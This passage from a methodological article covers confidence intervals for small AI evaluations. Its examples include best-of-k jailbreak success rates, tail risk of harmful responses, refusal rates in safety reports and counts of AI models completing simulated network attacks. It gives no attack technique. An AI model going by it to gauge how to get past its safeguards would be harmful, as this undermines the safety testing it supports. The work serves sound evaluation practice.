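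An evaluator comparing two models or methods should therefore give both the same number of attempts, k, and preferably report success rates for several values of k. A sensible baseline is to repeat the original prompt the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, for one Llama 2 model, repeating each unmodified prompt 50 times succeeded on 83% of the prompts. The best attack in an earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

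More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one response in 63% of sets of 100 harmless responses. These false alarms may account for part of a high k-attempt rate, so evaluators need to check the judge on the same best-of-k procedure that produces the score.

### The worst result found

Red-teamers often care most about the worst response they found. In Example B that response scores 0.9. No bootstrap resample can have a higher maximum, and about 65% of them have exactly that maximum. The percentile interval for the maximum is therefore 0.1 to 0.9, and the BCa interval, counting half the ties, is 0.3 to 0.9. Neither interval allows for a worse response. The acceleration does not correct this, because it is always 0.141 for ten scores with a single highest one, whether that score exceeds the next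 by 0.01 or by 0.6.

Exchangeability does allow a statement about future prompts without any model of the tail. If ties are impossible, the highest score among n old and m new prompts is equally likely to be any of them, so it is new with probability

m / (n + m)

After ten prompts, the next ten have a 50% chance of producing a new worst score, and the next 100 have a 91% chance. The zero-count formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on the share of all such prompts that would score above the observed maximum. Neither result limits how severe those responses could be.

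The chance that at least one of m new prompts scores above a chosen threshold is 1 − Fᵐ, where F is the share of prompts that score at or below it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates F from the evaluation prompts. In Example B, one score in ten is above 0.5, so the estimated chance that at least one of 20 new prompts scores above 0.5 is 88%. For any threshold of 0.9 or more, the estimate is zero for any number of new prompts. Estimating the chance of scores above the observed maximum requires an assumption about the tail.

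#### Tail models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with a more informative measurement than pass or fail. For each prompt they estimate the probability p that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if every sampled response was safe. Then they take these steps:

1. Convert each probability to ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest values of ψ and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts at least that high.
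3. Fit a straight line and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. The method assumes that the evaluation reached far enough into the tail for the line to hold, that future prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to earlier responses. The method also depends heavily on which ten prompts happened to be the worst.

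Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler model that assumed a normal distribution for ψ was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues' forecasts are useful for planning but much less precise than a confidence interval for an average.

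Estimating the shape of a tail takes far more data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured how heavy the tail of a model's toxicity scores was with and without noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, which put 100 scores in the top 5%, the two shape estimates differed by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

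The bounded scale caused another error. Scores piled up just below 1, which made the tails look very heavy, but the tails looked light after a logit transformation. An evaluation with 20 prompts has only one score in the top 5%, while Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in tail shape between two models requires about 1,570 such scores per model, or about 31,400 prompts each.

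## What evaluators report, and how to choose and state an interval

Many evaluators don't report an interval. Arawjo cites a count in which 84% of benchmark papers contain no statistics. He also found no measure of uncertainty in two popular evaluation tools, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, and he thinks the plain bar charts in his own earlier tool, ChainForge, made overconfident decisions more likely.

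### Percentages and counts in safety reports

AI companies often state a safety result as a bare percentage. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The precision of such a figure depends on the number of requests. If 91.5% came from 43 refusals in 47 requests, the Wilson interval would be 0.80 to 0.97. With 915 refusals in 1,000 requests, it would be 0.90 to 0.93, provided the requests were not mostly variations on a few jailbreaks.

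Outside evaluators do the same. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated network attacks. It describes their success at evasion, 52% and 51%, as "essentially unchanged". A claim of no change needs an interval as much as a claim of improvement does. With 100 independent attempts per model, the interval for that one-point difference would be −13 to 15 percentage points, which is consistent with a sizeable change in either direction.

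Counts are more useful because readers can compute their own intervals from them. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's easier network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The exact 95% intervals are 0.26 to 0.88 for the newer version and 0.07 to 0.65 for the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least this uneven would happen 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

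One success is enough to show that a model can do something. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. This result establishes the capability but provides little evidence about reliability.

AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the harder Zero Energy network in "every completed run". This excludes GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, which was stopped by an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The table has the exact 95% intervals for both models.

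| Runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 | 0.735 to 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed | 0.715 to 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, counting the stopped run as a failure | 0.615 to 0.998 |

Leaving out the stopped run is right if the problem was unrelated to the model's performance. If runs crashed more often when a model was doing badly, leaving them out would inflate the success rate, so evaluators should report how many runs they dropped and why. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. If it also had 12 attempts, its upper limit would be 0.265, far below the newer models' lower limits, so a dozen runs are enough to separate them on this network.

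### Intervals in research papers

Researchers who do report intervals use many kinds. In 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with 50% probability. To bootstrap an interval for it, METR resampled families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. Two of the papers discussed earlier used Wilson intervals for rates near zero.

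*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) examines how settings such as web search affect benchmark results. It uses mixed models with a separate baseline for each prompt, so repeated runs of one prompt don't count as independent evidence. It reports odds ratios with 95% Wald intervals. These are safer than Wald intervals for a proportion, because the usual calculation is on the log scale and can't produce a negative ratio. They are still unusable when a model passes or fails every item under one condition, because the estimated ratio is then infinite or zero.

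Readers need more than the label "bootstrap" to interpret an interval. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared two ways of calculating calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Across 125 combinations of five models, five data sets and five prompt wordings, the results differed by 0.149 on average, with a "95% bootstrap CI" of 0.118 to 0.184. The details are in a supplement. What the bootstrap resampled probably matters more here than whether the interval is percentile or BCa. Each model appears in 25 of the combinations, so an interval from resampling all 125 as if they were independent would be little help in predicting how a sixth model would behave.

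### What official guidance asks for

NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices, including some for analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. For small evaluations, the interval is the better choice because the estimated standard error is zero when, for example, all 12 of 12 runs succeed.

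AI 800-3, the companion report by Keller and colleagues, covers methods in more detail. NIST says no single formula suits every evaluation and leaves evaluators to choose one that fits their goals. For generalized accuracy, it accepts the simple standard error, though a mixed model can narrow the interval if the evaluator makes extra assumptions.

The mixed model also shows where more data would help. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. Results varied more between questions in the table set than in the fallacy set, and less between runs of the same question. An evaluator who wants a narrower interval for accuracy on such questions in general would therefore gain more from adding questions to the table set than to the fallacy set, where repeated runs would help relatively more.

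Arawjo notes that Keller and colleagues analyse only pass-or-fail data and warn that very small benchmarks limit what any frequentist method (one judged by its performance over repeated samples) can do. He also finds that guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for uncertainty estimates without specifying which methods to use on small samples.

International guidance has the same gap. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) comes from a network of nine countries and the European Union, and builds on the NIST draft. It advises evaluators to choose the number of items and trials by weighing statistical power against cost, and to check automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample. But interpreting results is outside its scope, and so are red-teaming, agent evaluations, expert assessments and human uplift studies, which are the evaluations most likely to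 have only a dozen runs or three graders.

### What software does by default

Without specific guidance, many evaluators will use their software's default interval. SciPy's default BCa interval uses 9,999 replicates. For the mean in Example B, about 30 of those replicates lie above the percentile that sets the upper limit.

*Spark-LLM-Eval* offers percentile and BCa intervals, plus t intervals for means and Wilson intervals for proportions. Its description of the bootstrap uses 1,000 replicates, and only about three of them would fall above Example B's upper limit. The software is mainly for evaluating hundreds of thousands of responses, where the choice between these intervals rarely matters for an average. An evaluator with 30 pass-or-fail items should choose the Wilson interval.

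Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses a method based on the type of score and the sample size, and BCa is not among its defaults. It draws each interval as a band that fades outwards through the 68%, 90%, 95% and 99% levels, with no dot at the mean. This makes it harder to treat the 95% limit as a boundary between possible and impossible values.

No default can choose the target or the sampling unit.

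### A small study that used BCa

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* is a rare example of a small language-model study that explains its choice of BCa. The researchers asked six models to summarise eight research abstracts under a baseline prompt and six alternatives. They scored how closely each summary matched its abstract, then subtracted the baseline score from each alternative's score. This gave 48 paired differences for each alternative prompt and measure.

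They used BCa because they wanted an interval that could be asymmetric. That would have been a good reason for a mean but, as noted earlier, BCa's acceleration can't provide asymmetry for the median of 48 values. They chose the median partly to protect against outliers and partly because some teaching notes had used it in an example with 50 observations.

The effective sample size was also smaller than 48. The 48 differences came from eight abstracts and six models, and an abstract that is easy to summarise probably affects all six of its differences. The researchers had eight sampling units for generalising to new abstracts.

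The researchers sensibly required each finding to pass a second test, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test corrected for multiple comparisons. Every result that passed this test also had a BCa interval that excluded zero, but 30% of the results with such intervals failed the test. The researchers took this as a sign that the corrected test had prevented overstatement. But the comparison can't show that BCa itself was too lenient, because they didn't widen the BCa intervals to account for the number of comparisons. If there were no real effects, about three of 60 accurate 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance.

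### Before choosing an interval

Before running the evaluation, the evaluator should write down what the score estimates. The statement needs to specify the model version, the safeguards, the kind of prompt and the number of attempts allowed. For example, "the chance that one attempt by a contractor on our red team gets this model to give disallowed cyber assistance" is specific enough to guide the later decisions, while "the model's robustness" is too vague.

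Some uncertainty remains even with fixed prompts and temperature 0, because differences in hardware and in how a server groups requests can change a model's answers (Indeed, *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation*, 2026).

Evaluators should name the **sampling unit**. They can identify it by asking what a second team would replace if it repeated the evaluation to check the claim. If that team would write new jailbreaks, the jailbreak is the unit, even if the first team tried many versions of each one. If it would also recruit new experts, the expert is a second unit.

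With fewer than about six units, it is best to show every result, because a 95% interval will usually be very wide or unreliable. For rare outcomes, the smaller of the success and failure counts matters more than the total number of units.

This step is more useful before the evaluation than after. If a model succeeds about half the time, an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points requires 93 independent units.

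**Ties and boundary values.** An evaluator can quickly check for these by listing the distinct scores and their frequencies. If all the scores are equal, she can rule out every ordinary bootstrap interval. If most are equal, the BCa limits may depend on how the software treats ties. Whatever interval she uses, she should also recompute the score with each unit left out and report any large change.

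### Choosing by type of score

The table collects the choices that the evidence in earlier sections supports for small samples.

| Score | Interval | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Wilson | Use Clopper-Pearson if a low upper limit could cause harm |
| No successes, or no failures | Clopper-Pearson | Never report zero width |
| Mean of fractions or rubric grades | t interval on the logit scale | Report the share of severe results separately |
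| Difference in pass rates, same items | Bonett-Price | Usually wider than necessary with 15 items |
| F1 | Pseudo-count bootstrap | Count the true cases, not just the items |
| AUC, or another smooth score without a simple formula | BCa | Needs several dozen independent units |
| Median | Percentile bootstrap | Says little about rare severe harm |
| Mean over a few clusters | t interval on cluster averages | Consider a correlation from earlier data |
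| Mean over a few graders | Mixed model | Show each grader's average |
| Any score checked repeatedly during testing | Confidence sequence | Requires more attempts |

Several rows may apply to one evaluation. A success rate from ten jailbreaks with five versions each needs the clustered method, and so does an AUC computed from messages by a dozen users. When two rows conflict, the one about how the data arose should take priority over the one about the type of score.

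The number of comparisons also affects the choice of interval. In an example from Arawjo, eight models with five prompts each produce 780 pairs to compare. If all the combinations were equally good, accurate 95% intervals for the differences would exclude zero about 39 times by chance. His software widens the intervals with the Šidák method, which sets the confidence level of each to 0.95^(1/m) for m independent comparisons. Ten comparisons therefore need 99.5% intervals.

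This adjustment is a problem for BCa because it pushes the limits far into the tail of the bootstrap distribution. At the 99.5% level, only about five replicates in a million would lie above the upper limit for Example B.

### Where BCa fits

BCa is most useful when the evaluator has several dozen independent units and the statistic is skewed, changes smoothly with the data, and has no simple interval formula. The AUC of a safety monitor fits this description if the test includes enough harmful and harmless outputs. So does the ratio of two models' mean harm scores, if the mean in the denominator is well above zero.

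Some statistics look suitable for BCa but are not smooth. Calibration error adds up absolute differences between confidence and accuracy, and an absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. BCa's theory is therefore least reliable for a well-calibrated model, whose differences are close to zero. Karmakar and Chatterjee also measure prompt sensitivity as a model's highest accuracy minus its lowest across four prompt wordings. Random variation alone makes this number positive, and the highest-scoring wording can change between resamples.

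An evaluator who uses BCa should report the sampling unit, the number of replicates, the software version, z₀ and *a*. If *a* is near its maximum (for a mean, 0.141 with ten units and 0.162 with fifty), one unit provides most of the skewness correction.

### Checking the choice by simulation

Coverage figures from other people's simulations may not apply to an evaluation with a different size or structure. An evaluator can simulate her own design instead, as Indeed's engineers did with theirs:

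1. Describe a few populations that the data can't rule out, including one with more severe harm than the sample contained.
2. Draw 2,000 data sets from each, with the same number of units, runs and graders as the real evaluation.
3. Compute the interval for each data set with the code intended for the real data.
4. Count separately how many intervals lie entirely below the true value and how many lie entirely above it.

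With 2,000 data sets, the estimated coverage of a 95% interval is accurate to about one percentage point.

For pass-or-fail scores, evaluators can compute an interval's coverage exactly from binomial probabilities instead of simulating it. With 20 attempts and a true success rate of 5%, coverage is 92.5% for the Wilson interval, 98.4% for the Clopper-Pearson interval, and at most 64% for BCa.

Example B is a harder case. If we treat its ten scores as the whole population of prompts, about 9% of logit t intervals from samples of ten lie entirely below the true mean, and fewer than 1% lie entirely above it. The 9% is much lower than the normal-theory interval's 24%, but still well above the intended 2.5%.

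The evaluator can compensate by using a higher nominal confidence level. In the same population, about 3% of 99% logit t intervals lie entirely below the true mean. For Example B, the 99% interval is 0.03 to 0.60, and its upper limit equals that of Hoeffding's interval to two decimal places. Ten prompts are too few to justify a much narrower interval for the mean harm unless the evaluator has other evidence about how often severe responses occur.

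### Wording the result

A reader should be able to tell from the text what the evaluators counted, which interval they used and what it applies to. For Example A, a suitable sentence, if all of its details are true, would be:

> Red-teamers made 20 independent attempts, a number we fixed in advance, and obtained the forbidden behaviour in 1. The estimated success rate for attempts of this kind against this version of the model is 0.05 (95% Clopper-Pearson interval 0.001 to 0.25).

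For Example B, the sentence has to mention the one response that dominates the score:

> The mean harm score across ten independently written prompts, with one response each, was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% logit t interval for prompts of this kind, 0.05 to 0.45). However, one response scored 0.9 and made up more than half of the total. In a check on similar data, the upper limit was too low about 9% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%.
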